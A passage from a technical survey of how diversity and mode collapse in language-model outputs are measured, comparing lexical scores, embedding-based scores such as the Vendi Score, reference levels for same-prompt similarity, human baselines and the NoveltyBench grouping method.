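Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that EAD stayed roughly level as sentences grew longer, because they tested it on much more text. They scored 2,000 sentences at a time with a vocabulary of 30,522. At 50 words per sentence, that makes 100,000 words, more than three times the vocabulary, and the correction multiplies the score by 3.4. Fifty metaphors of 30 tokens each contain only 1,500 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 the correction raises the score by about 1.5%. The correction can therefore matter for a large corpus, but it barely changes the score in a typical test of repeated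 short answers. Even on large collections, EAD can still decline with length, as Liu and colleagues found on Twitter data. They recommend checking how it behaves on the training data before using it.

They also compared both scores with crowdworkers' ratings of ten dialogue models. The rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.42 for Distinct-1 to 0.62 for EAD on everyday conversations, and from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. With only ten models, a few changes in rank could account for the larger gain. On everyday conversations, one model ranked third in the human ratings but eighth by EAD.

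### How far the scores agree with each other

Shaib and colleagues compared these measures on news summaries by six instruction-tuned models, using 500 articles from each of two datasets. Compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most of the other word-based scores, so reporting several of them provides less independent evidence than it seems to. The team recommends reporting compression ratios for words and for parts of speech, Self-BLEU, and self-repetition, which counts how many other texts contain each four-word phrase in a given text.

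They include Self-BLEU because it correlated only weakly with the other scores. However, seven of the nine Self-BLEU values for the first dataset were 0.003 or lower, so there was very little variation to correlate. Summaries of different articles rarely share long phrases, but repeated answers to one prompt often do, so Self-BLEU might correlate much more strongly with the other scores in a test of mode collapse.

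Text length also distorts many of these scores, so comparisons between texts of equal length are the most informative. On the second dataset, summaries by Google's Flan-T5 and by journalists both averaged 21 words. Flan-T5's summaries were more repetitive, with a compression ratio of 2.67 against 2.28 for the journalists, and a ratio for parts of speech of 6.22 against 5.41. The Self-BLEU scores barely differed, at 0.001 for Flan-T5 and zero for the journalists.

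Shaib and colleagues also scored essays by people who wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The three groups' essays had average lengths within five words of each other. The compression ratio was 2.90 for people writing alone, 2.94 with GPT-3 and 3.06 with InstructGPT, and the groups ranked in the same order on the other scores. The differences are small, but lexical scores can evidently detect a loss of variety when the texts are similar in length.

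### How far they agree with people

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) collected human judgments of diversity, which Shaib and colleagues did not. Their experiment separates wording from ideas much as sets A and B do. They asked crowdworkers to write five replies to a prompt, varying the content as much as possible, then to choose one reply and rephrase it five times. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull."

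The researchers then tested how well various scores distinguished the two kinds of set. They averaged Distinct-n over phrases of one to five words and had other crowdworkers rate each set's diversity.

| Task | Distinct-n, correlation with varied content | Human ratings, correlation | Distinct-n, sets sorted correctly | Human ratings, sets sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.57 | 0.85 | 77% | 95% |
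| Replies to Reddit comments | 0.34 | 0.63 | 67% | 81% |
| Completing a three-word prompt | 0.33 | 0.78 | 68% | 89% |

Guessing would sort 50% of the sets correctly, so Distinct-n did carry some information about content, which makes sense because different ideas usually need different words. But Tevet and Berant also put together 3,000 sets in which Distinct-n had no correlation with variety of content. On samples of 200 of these sets per task, human ratings still had correlations of 0.70 to 0.84 with variety of content. Evidently, sets with similar Distinct-n scores can differ in ideas in ways that people readily notice.

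The result reversed when the researchers varied a model's temperature instead. Distinct-n followed temperature more closely than human ratings did, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 against 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mainly changes a text's form rather than its content. Their models, which included GPT-2, were far weaker than current ones. At high temperatures they wrote garbled sentences such as "Several shells, the fire department came just in time," so distinct-n was probably responding partly to errors.

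*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested the effect of errors. Three models wrote sets of four sentences that had to include given words, such as dog, walk and park. The researchers also made damaged versions of these sets, for instance by shuffling the words. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set. On 70 pairs of undamaged sets, its choice of the more diverse set matched the choices of five human annotators 80.6% of the time on average.

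Overall, Self-BLEU-3 agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse only 48–53% of the time, which is about chance. Distinct-4 agreed 62–69% of the time. Self-BLEU-3's agreement was 67–74% on well-formed sentences, but only 28–40% on nonsensical or shuffled ones. Shuffling all the words in each sentence raised Distinct-4 from 93.0% to 99.9%, because shuffled sentences share almost no four-word phrases.

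GPT-4o had instructions not to count nonsense as diversity, so this failure is partly a result of the test's design. Still, most users would want a score to ignore nonsense. On another dataset, where models explained why a statement made no sense, Self-BLEU-3 agreed with GPT-4o 77% of the time, the same as the best meaning-based score. Lexical scores can work reasonably well if all the answers are coherent. Base models produce more incoherent answers than chat models, which can inflate the base model's score and make a chat model's retention look too low.

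A prompted chat model can also raise its lexical scores by rewording the same idea, and Karouzos and colleagues even saw EAD rise after post-training. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how lexical scores can mislead someone trying to restore diversity. They had the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B write answers together, switching between models at word boundaries, and compared several rules for when to switch. They scored each rule from 0 to 1 on how much diversity it offered across a range of quality levels.

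| Method | Average over lexical measures | Average over measures of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 0.273 | 0.128 |
| Switching at random | 0.493 | 0.409 |
| Best switching rule | 0.495 | 0.452 |

The best rule beat random switching on the measures of meaning but not on the measures of wording. Random switching still scored about three times as high on average as the chat model alone on the measures of meaning, so Wang and colleagues' claim that its gains collapse there is too strong for the averages. However, it produced none of the best combinations of quality and diversity on one of those measures.

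## Measuring variety of meaning with embeddings

Embedding-based scores compare answers by meaning, so in principle they can detect that "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" express the same idea. An embedding model first turns each answer into a vector, and a formula then turns the set of vectors into one number. Choices at either step can change a retention figure even when the answers stay the same.

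### From answers to similarities

An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers. The list is the same size for every text, for example 384 numbers with a small model called MiniLM. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as a vector and usually scale it to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

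The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For vectors of length 1, this means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose an embedding model turned each answer into just two numbers, and three answers had the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The first and second have a similarity of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, the first and third 0.6, and the second and third 0.96.

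### Average distance

Mean pairwise cosine similarity is the average over all pairs, which is 0.79 in this example. A lower average means more varied answers. Many authors instead report mean cosine distance, which is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. Retention only makes sense when calculated from distances, because a ratio of similarities would be higher for the more uniform model.

Rao's quadratic entropy, or Rao's Q, is almost the same quantity. It averages the dissimilarity of every answer with every answer, including itself:

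Q = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cos(i, j)).

The three answers above have a Q of 0.14. With cosine dissimilarity, Q is the mean cosine distance multiplied by (n − 1)/n, so the two differ by only 2% for 50 answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that Q is also the total variance of the vectors, so it can be split into variety within groups and variety between groups. They had 15 chat models each write 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics. Q averaged 0.191 within a single model's answers and 0.341 when all the models' answers were pooled. A single model therefore produced a little over half of the pooled variety on average, and differences between models accounted for the rest.

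Mean similarity can hide repetition. Suppose one model gives six answers that form three pairs of exact duplicates, and answers from different pairs have a similarity of 0. Another model gives six answers that all have a similarity of 0.2 with one another. Both sets have a mean similarity of 0.2, but the first contains only three different answers.

### The Vendi Score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a measure from ecology that distinguishes these cases. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species, which equals the actual number if all species are equally common and is lower if a few dominate. The Vendi Score is likewise the effective number of different answers in a set. It ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, the number of answers, when every pair has a similarity of 0. The two sets of six score 3.0 and 5.5.

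To calculate the score, put the similarities in an n × n table, with 1s on the diagonal where each answer meets itself, and divide every entry by n. Then find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These show how much of the set lies along each of n perpendicular directions, and they add up to 1, so they can serve as shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

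If every pair among five answers has similarity s, the eigenvalue for the direction all five share is (1 + 4s)/5, and the other four eigenvalues are each (1 − s)/5. At a similarity of 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 0.84 and the others are each 0.04, so the entropy is 0.66 and the score is about 1.9. At 0.7, the first is 0.76 and the others are each 0.06, so the score is about 2.4.

Five different ideas can therefore score far below five, so the absolute score is a poor guide to how many ideas a reader would count. Answers to one prompt share a topic and usually a format, and Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.70 between such answers even when they expressed different ideas. Five answers with that similarity to one another would score about 2.4.

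The score also grows with the number of answers. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.7, five answers score 2.4 and 50 answers score 5.8. Comparing models therefore requires the same number of answers from each, as with Self-BLEU.

Average similarity can miss repetition, as Friedman and Dieng found when they scored 2,500 molecules from each of several generative models. A hidden Markov model, a simple kind of sequence model, was among the most diverse by average similarity. It was the least diverse by the Vendi Score because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. Average similarity could also overstate the diversity of a chat model that repeats a few jokes and occasionally produces an odd one.

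Some papers report Vendi Scores of different orders, so a score is hard to interpret without its order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the original score, which has order 1, to other orders. Lower orders give more weight to the small eigenvalues, and the infinite order uses only the largest. For five answers with pairwise similarities of 0.8, the score is 2.9 at order 0.5, 1.9 at order 1 and 1.2 at infinite order.

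### Counting directions

Effective rank uses the same entropy formula, but first subtracts the average vector from each answer's vector, which removes what the answers have in common. The formula then gives the effective number of directions in which the answers differ, regardless of how large the differences are.

The table applies three scores to five answers whose pairs all have the same similarity.

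| Similarity of every pair | Rao's Q | Vendi Score | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

Mean cosine distance and Rao's Q measure how far apart the answers lie. Effective rank measures how many directions they spread in, and the Vendi Score responds to both. Five slight rewordings of one sentence could have the same effective rank as five unrelated ideas if each rewording differs in its own way.

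This happened with real metaphors when Schaeffer and colleagues ranked their 12 topics by the variety within each model's answers. Time was the least diverse topic by Rao's Q but the second most diverse by effective rank. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

The choice of score also changes how large an improvement looks. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, Rao's Q for the pooled answers rose by 30% and effective rank by 175%.

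Retention figures differ just as much. If a base model's five answers all have pairwise similarities of 0.7 and a chat model's have 0.8, retention is 67% on Rao's Q, 80% on the Vendi Score and 100% on effective rank. The Vendi figure is inflated because the score cannot fall below 1. A chat model that gave the same answer five times would still have 41% retention. Subtracting 1 from both scores before dividing removes this floor, giving 66% retention in the original example and zero when the chat model's answers are identical.

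Retention is meaningless for a score that can be negative, such as truncated entropy, which Peeperkorn and colleagues used alongside the Vendi Score.

### What the similarities depend on

These formulas measure variety of meaning only if the similarities they use are based on meaning. Friedman and Dieng calculated Vendi Scores for sets of five captions that different people had written for the same photograph. They defined similarity as overlap in words and short phrases, and the sets scored 4.88 out of 5 on average. The captions in each set described the same scene, so a similarity based on meaning would presumably have given a much lower score.

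Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, applied the Vendi Score to both kinds of similarity. They collected up to 32 solutions per maths problem from base and chat models in the Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron families. One set of vectors recorded each solution's distinctive words and two-word phrases, and the other came from the embedding model BGE-M3. In every family, base models scored higher than chat models with both sets of vectors, although the word-based scores were higher overall. This agreement is reassuring, but incorrect solutions accounted for much of the base models' variety, especially for Nemotron.

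Similarity scores from different embedding models can't be compared directly, even when the models are all trained to capture meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity within each language model's metaphors of 0.805 with an OpenAI embedding model and 0.831 with a Google one. The texts were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the embedding models. Many embedding models give almost any two texts a fairly high similarity, partly because a few coordinates dominate the cosine.

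An embedding also loses information because it has to represent a whole answer with a fixed number of coordinates. It therefore tends to preserve the topic better than a single decisive detail, and it loses more from long texts. Two replies that use the same sentence to name different Fields Medal winners will probably have similar embeddings. Conversely, two statements of the same idea can have dissimilar embeddings because they differ in tone or format.

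Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity identifies answers that share an idea. They had Claude Fable 5, a language model, label the core idea of 100 answers to each of 15 prompts. On the median prompt, a random pair of answers that shared an idea had a higher similarity than a random pair that did not about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Cosine similarity is therefore useful as an average over many pairs but unreliable for deciding whether two particular answers say the same thing.

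### Contradiction and entailment

Diversity can also be scored with natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) proposed this approach. A model trained for the task compares every pair of answers. In a simple version, each contradiction adds one point, each entailment subtracts one, and each neutral pair counts as zero. A higher total means more diversity.

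Testing whether one answer entails another can catch differences that cosine similarity misses. "You should buy a hybrid" and "You should not buy a hybrid" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may place them close together, but they give opposite advice. Entailment also has a direction, unlike cosine similarity. "Buy a Toyota RAV4 Hybrid" implies "Buy a hybrid", but the reverse is not true, so the first answer adds information to the second.

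The method suits recommendations, opinions and factual claims, but it is much less suitable for creative writing. Two jokes about coffee neither entail nor contradict each other, however different they are. Even "Maryam Mirzakhani won a Fields Medal" and "Terence Tao won a Fields Medal" are neutral, because both are true. The inference model must also compare every pair of answers in both directions, which takes 2,450 comparisons for 50 answers. Neither of the two large comparisons of diversity measures described next included an inference-based score, so it is unclear how one would rank against the others.

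### Which scores match judgments of diversity

Zhang and colleagues compared five embedding-based scores with seven word-based ones in an evaluation of commonsense generation. Three models wrote sets of four sentences from 1,497 word lists, and the researchers built further sets with deliberately reduced diversity or quality.

To reduce diversity, the researchers replaced some sentences with paraphrases of others. One version had a sentence, its paraphrase and two other sentences. Another had two sentences with one paraphrase each, and a third had one sentence with two paraphrases and one other sentence. To reduce quality, they either asked the models for grammatical sentences that made no sense, shuffled the nouns and pronouns within each sentence, or shuffled all its words.

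When the researchers asked GPT-4o, their judge, which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second 87% of the time, even after they randomised the order. So they had it rate each set separately from 1 to 5, giving it eight pairs of human-rated sets as examples, and averaged five ratings per set. They compared only sets of similar quality and dropped pairs whose average ratings differed by less than half a point, which left between 1,414 and 1,916 pairs per model. A score was correct on a pair if it and GPT-4o ranked the same set as more diverse.

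The table gives the percentage correct on well-formed sets. Chamfer distance is the average distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour.

| Score | GPT-4-turbo | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score, order 0.5 | 80 | 72 | 77 |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | 78 | 73 | 77 |
| Chamfer distance | 80 | 68 | 74 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 72 | 72 | 74 |
| Self-BLEU-3 | 74 | 68 | 67 |

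The Vendi Scores did best overall, but embedding measures had only a modest advantage on these sets, and mean cosine similarity did slightly worse than Self-BLEU-3 on GPT-4-turbo's sentences. The advantage was much larger on the damaged sets, where embedding measures were correct 70–89% of the time and Self-BLEU-3 did worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues' finding that measures of content consistently beat measures of form therefore depends a good deal on the damaged sets.

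Nonsense can also raise embedding-based scores. For GPT-4-turbo, shuffling all the words barely changed the mean cosine distance (from 0.27 to 0.28), but grammatical nonsense raised it to 0.42 and raised the order-1 Vendi Score from 2.0 to 2.6.

The five trained annotators agreed only moderately about which sets were more diverse, so no score could match all of them. The study also used only one embedding model, SimCSE, and sets of four short sentences, which contain far less text than 50 stories by a base model.

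Cosine similarity may also succeed partly because it picks up differences in wording. Schaeffer and colleagues note that it was the best automatic measure of varied content in Tevet and Berant's experiment, though still worse than human raters. Its performance dropped on the sets where differences in wording did not indicate differences in content.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures without relying on a judge. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and increased one kind of variety at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how many broad fields the topics came from. A good measure should rank the collections from least to most varied. Averaged over the three kinds, the rank correlation was 0.88 for graph entropy and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Mean cosine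 distance did well on simulated vectors, but its correlation fell by about half on real sentences. Su and colleagues advise against it and recommend graph entropy, with the Vendi Score second.

Graph entropy, their first choice, is poorly suited to detecting mode collapse. It converts each answer's distances to the others into shares and measures how even those shares are. Halving every distance leaves the shares unchanged, so five evenly spaced rewordings score the same as five evenly spaced ideas. This matters more for a chat model that may have collapsed onto one idea than for a collection of Wikipedia sentences.

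Chamfer distance, which Su and colleagues recommend for detecting the number of topics, has a different problem. Near-duplicates can lower the score even when the number of ideas stays the same. In Zhang and colleagues' data, sets with two sentences and a paraphrase of each scored 0.03, while sets with three versions of one sentence plus another sentence scored 0.10. Both kinds of set contain two basic sentences, but in the first kind every answer has a near-duplicate. Fifty answers from a chat model will usually include many near-duplicates, so the score could be close to zero whether the answers contain five ideas or twenty.

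### Which score to report

The order-1 Vendi Score is the best main measure. It did better than mean cosine similarity in both comparisons, and it detects repeated answers and responds to distance as well as direction. Researchers should subtract 1 from the score before calculating retention.

Mean cosine distance is also worth reporting, despite Su and colleagues' advice. Its expected value doesn't depend on the number of answers, and because it is the most common embedding-based measure, it allows comparison with earlier work. If the two scores disagree, repeated answers are a likely cause. Effective rank can help explain a result, but cannot show on its own that a chat model has recovered varied ideas.

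Researchers should calculate every score with at least two embedding models, because the choice of model can change the result. In Su and colleagues' tests, mean cosine distance tracked both the number of topics and their evenness poorly with MiniLM, but reasonably well with Qwen3-Embedding. With E5, it tracked evenness well but the number of topics poorly. Schaeffer and colleagues' result for reworded prompts is more convincing because the prompts ranked in the same order with both of their embedding models.

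The two embedding models should come from different developers, and researchers should choose them before seeing any scores. Models trained to judge sentence similarity are preferable to those trained for search, whose distances may not reflect similarity of meaning. Researchers must calculate retention separately for each embedding model, because averaging the raw scores would mix two scales.

It also helps to test each embedding model on a few dozen pairs of answers to the same prompt, where half the pairs express one idea in different words and half express different ideas. If a model gives both kinds of pair about the same similarity, its diversity score will barely measure variety of ideas. Two embedding models can share a weakness, such as low sensitivity to names or negation, so agreement between them does not replace reading a sample of the answers.

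## How similar two different answers to one prompt already are

Answers to one prompt have fairly similar embeddings even when their ideas differ. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without a reference level, the score we would expect if the model had not collapsed. Two research teams drew different conclusions from much the same data, largely because they used different reference levels.

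### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that chat models converge on similar answers to open questions, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. They filtered WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, to build Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests. For the main tests they chose 100 of these, including requests for a metaphor about time, a 30-word essay on global warming and a motto for a self-help page.

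More than 70 chat models answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For the 25 models in the main results, which were the largest or strongest of their families, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across all the models in the full results, the share was about 70%. As a baseline, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

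Different models also gave similar answers. For any two of the 25 models, the average similarity between their answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote identical self-help mottos. When Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time, they saw "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

They also tried min-p sampling at a temperature of 2. Min-p discards tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one. They report that 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to address the problem in training.

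### Different ideas often score above 0.8

Jiang's team shared the answers of 43 models with Schaeffer and colleagues, who recalculated the baseline. Random pairs of answers had a median similarity of 0.11, and only about one in 2,000 scored above 0.8. But a random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air. Two answers that keep to the same topic will be more alike than that, however original they are.

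Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a more demanding reference level, the similarity between answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. For 15 prompts, they paired answers that Claude Fable 5 had labeled with different core ideas. For 50 prompts, they clustered the answers' embeddings and paired answers from different clusters.

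| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different idea labels | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues, min-p) | not reported | 81% | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. This can happen when two answers share a subject and a style. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, two descriptions of the Nissan R390 scored 0.855, although one describes a rally car with a six-cylinder engine and the other a Le Mans car with a V8.

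Chat models still seem to repeat ideas under the stricter comparison, though the random baseline made the effect look much larger. The original same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters, and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different idea labels.

The size of the remaining effect is uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues pooled answers from 43 models, so most of their different-idea pairs compare answers from two different models, whereas the original figures compare answers from the same model. If each model has its own habits of phrasing, two answers from one model that express different ideas will have a similarity above 0.70, and the ratio will shrink. The researchers checked whether each model has a general style and found that answers to different prompts were no more alike within a model (0.111) than between models (0.109), but they could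 not rule out a style that appears only within a topic.

Jiang and colleagues call the 61.2% a share of response pairs, but it may be a share of prompts. The chart they cite seems to have the same form as their main one, which counts prompts by average similarity. If so, the ratio compares averages with individual pairs and could be too high or too low.

The reference level varies widely between prompts. With idea labels it ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, and with clusters from 0.26 to 0.90. A fixed threshold of 0.8 is therefore easy to exceed on some prompts and hard on others. The level may vary partly because some requests leave little room for variety. Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers each of 100 requests allowed, and 19% of the ratings were "fewer than 3" while 35% were "more than 20". But the models' average similarity was 0.80 on the more open requests and 0.84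 on the others, so a shortage of possible answers explains little of the overall level.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the conclusion about training. They argue that nobody has shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is little evidence about other remedies. Just rewording the prompts did raise their embedding scores.

### One river instead of two clusters

The claim of two clusters came from a plot that reduced each embedding to two dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new metaphors from 15 models and found that two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model. For the original answers about time, they captured 18–19%. Groups that are far apart in the full embedding can easily overlap in such a plot.

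They then ran three clustering methods on the new answers, using many more dimensions. All three found more than two groups for every topic, but the count ranged from 4 to 52. When they reduced the original answers to the same sample size, two of the methods found only one to three groups. This makes the clustering weak evidence against the original description.

The idea labels are more convincing. Claude Fable 5 read each metaphor about time and recorded everything it compared time to, without using embeddings.

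| | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 15 | 43 |
| Number of answers | 750 | 2,150 |
| Answers with a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Next most common image | sculptor, 18.4% | thief, 4.5% |
| Answers with weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| River's share of answers with one image | 85.1% | 92.0% |

The first three percentages for the new answers add up to more than 100% because 132 of those answers offered several metaphors. Both samples had one dominant image and many rare ones, and weaving ranked below second place in both. The 43 models are not the same set as the 25 behind the original plot, so weaving may have been more common in the plot's answers.

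This correction makes the models look more repetitive. Among the new answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.86, where two equally common images would give 2.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the rare images matter because a prompt can draw out an alternative that the models already produce. That is reasonable, but 26 of the 37 images in the new sample appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors, and only five models gave such answers. Those models in effect answered as if they had been given a list prompt, so the rare images are weaker evidence of what a user would see in a single metaphor.

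Apart from 15 worked examples, a language model assigned all the labels. A separate instance of Claude Fable 5 then labelled 100 answers from each sample without seeing the earlier labels. Its labels for whether a river was present matched the earlier ones for all 100 of the new answers and 98 of the original ones. Two instances of one model could share a mistake, but a river is easy to recognise. The count of rare images is less reliable, because it depends on decisions such as whether a tide is a kind of river.

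Time is also an unusually narrow topic. In a separate labelling of the new answers, each topic's most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time and 72% of those about change, compared with 23–24% for silence, food, hope, beauty and nature.

### How to build a reference level

A researcher can set a reference level for any prompt by labelling the idea in each of about 100 answers and measuring the similarity between answers with different labels. The person or model that assigns the labels should see only the text. If the labels come from embeddings, the method is partly circular, because the same distances are used both to define the groups and to measure how far apart they are.

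The researcher should also decide what counts as one idea before looking at any scores. Finer labels split one idea into several, so some pairs of similar answers count as different. This tends to raise the reference level, which makes the same model look less collapsed. Repeating the calculation with coarser and finer labels shows how much this choice matters.

Suppose d is the average similarity between answers with different ideas, s is the average between answers with the same idea, and p is the chance that two random answers share an idea. The average similarity of the whole set is then

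m = p × s + (1 − p) × d, so p = (m − d) / (s − d).

If m is 0.80, s is 0.90 and d is 0.70, two random answers share an idea 50% of the time. If d were instead set to the random-pair baseline of 0.11, the result would be 87%. The answers are the same in both calculations, but the lower d makes the model look far more repetitive.

If every answer has a label, a researcher can calculate p directly from the counts and doesn't need the formula. The formula is useful when a researcher can label only a sample, or wants to interpret an average similarity that someone else has published. It assumes that s and d are about the same in the labelled sample as in the full set.

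### The missing human baseline

A reference level based on different ideas gives the similarity to expect when two answers express different ideas, but not how often they should. People also have favourite answers. Many would complete "as busy as a" with the same word, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. A model that uses a river in 80.5% of its metaphors for time might have collapsed or might be reflecting what people write.

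Deciding between these explanations requires many human answers to the same prompts. Neither team has a usable set, and the *NoveltyBench* comparison with GPT-4o used only eight people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts but did not use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Their suspicion is plausible. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people to complete surveys about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing and pasting. Suspected use of language models ranged from under 10% on the recruitment site Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These are estimates, because the researchers could not be certain who had used a model. They collected the data in July and August 2025, before AI agents that can fill in a web survey by themselves were widely available.

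The suspected machine-written answers had an average similarity of 0.535, against 0.347 for the others. Contamination would therefore make people's answers look too uniform and understate a chat model's collapse. The error depends heavily on the amount of contamination. If a machine-written answer is about as similar to a human one as two human answers are to each other, 10% contamination would raise the average similarity only from 0.347 to 0.349, while 80% would raise it to 0.467. A sample with a few machine-written answers may still be useful for averages, but a typical Mechanical Turk sample would not be.

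Measures to stop study participants from using AI are only partly effective. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had, but suspected AI use on Prolific was already low. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and asking participants directly about AI use.

Older text avoids the problem. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) takes its human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of about 303,000 prompt and story pairs from a Reddit forum. The collection dates from 2018, before ChatGPT. The paper uses three prompts that attracted many replies, with one story per author, and keeps duplicates because repetition is part of what it measures. However, the writers chose prompts they liked and could read earlier replies, so they may have avoided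 ideas already used. That would make their stories more varied than those of people who hadn't seen other replies.

The choice of human text can also change the results. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) tests this with TruthfulQA, a dataset whose questions each have several approved human answers. Replacing one approved answer with another changed the scale of the similarity scores and reversed the order of two small chat models. The main finding held with both answers: each chat model's answers scored as more novel than its base model's. A human baseline should therefore include at least two separate samples.

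A study can measure what post-training changed without human answers, by comparing a chat model with its base model. To claim that the chat model is less varied than people, it also needs human answers.

### Why each model needs its own reference level

Neither team tested base models, though Jiang and colleagues list doing so as future work. What follows is therefore an inference from their results on chat models.

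Base models sometimes drift off topic, and an off-topic answer lowers the average similarity without giving the user another usable idea. Suppose a chat model's 50 answers have an average similarity of 0.80. The base model's on-topic answers are just as similar to each other, but ten of its 50 answers are off topic. If every pair that includes one of those ten has a similarity of 0.11, the base model's average falls to 0.55. The chat model's retention, calculated from cosine distances, is then only 44%, although both models offer the same variety of usable ideas. With five off-topic answers, retention would be 60%. Real off-topic answers would usually keep some connection to the prompt, so they should still lower retention, but by less than this.

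The results for small chat models fit this explanation. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 had an average similarity above 0.8 on 85% of prompts, while the half-billion-parameter version did on only 23%. The small model's answers might contain a wider range of ideas, but they probably also contain more mistakes and follow instructions less closely. Jiang and colleagues did not measure quality, so their data cannot separate these possible causes of the lower similarity.

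Removing off-topic answers may not be enough, because base models also vary more in format and tone. Suppose two answers from a base model have an average similarity of 0.60 when their ideas differ and 0.70 when they match. For the chat model, which has a more consistent style, the figures are 0.75 and 0.85. If the overall average is 0.65 for the base model and 0.80 for the chat model, the formula gives both models a 50% chance that two answers share an idea. Measured by raw cosine distance, the chat model would retain 57% of the base model's diversity. Using 0.75 and 0.85 for both models would give the base model an impossible chance of −100%.

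Researchers should therefore label a sample of on-topic answers from each model and calculate d and s separately for each. The labeller has to apply the same rule for what counts as one idea to both models, and should not know which model wrote which answer. Each prompting method also needs its own reference level, because a new prompt can change a chat model's style as well as its ideas.

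## Counting answers that differ for the user

*NoveltyBench* measures how many different suggestions a model can offer a user by sorting the model's answers into groups and counting the groups. This is more direct than measuring word overlap or cosine distance, neither of which gives that number. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise, the answers are functionally equivalent, like two stories with the same plot but different character names.

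The five metaphors in set A are also equivalent, at least for a reader who wants a fresh image, because they all compare time to moving water. Set A therefore forms one group and set B forms five, but Distinct-n and Self-BLEU rate set A as more diverse.

### From answers to groups

Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 prompts. These ask for a random choice, one of many correct facts, a piece of creative writing or an opinion. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o selected requests that allow varied answers, and it agreed with human labels on 85% of them in a check of 100 requests.

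The team also labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different. They used 1,000 pairs to train a classifier based on DeBERTa-v3-large, a fairly small language model, and kept 100 to test it. The scoring has five steps:

1. Ask a model the same question in ten separate conversations at temperature 1.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing group.
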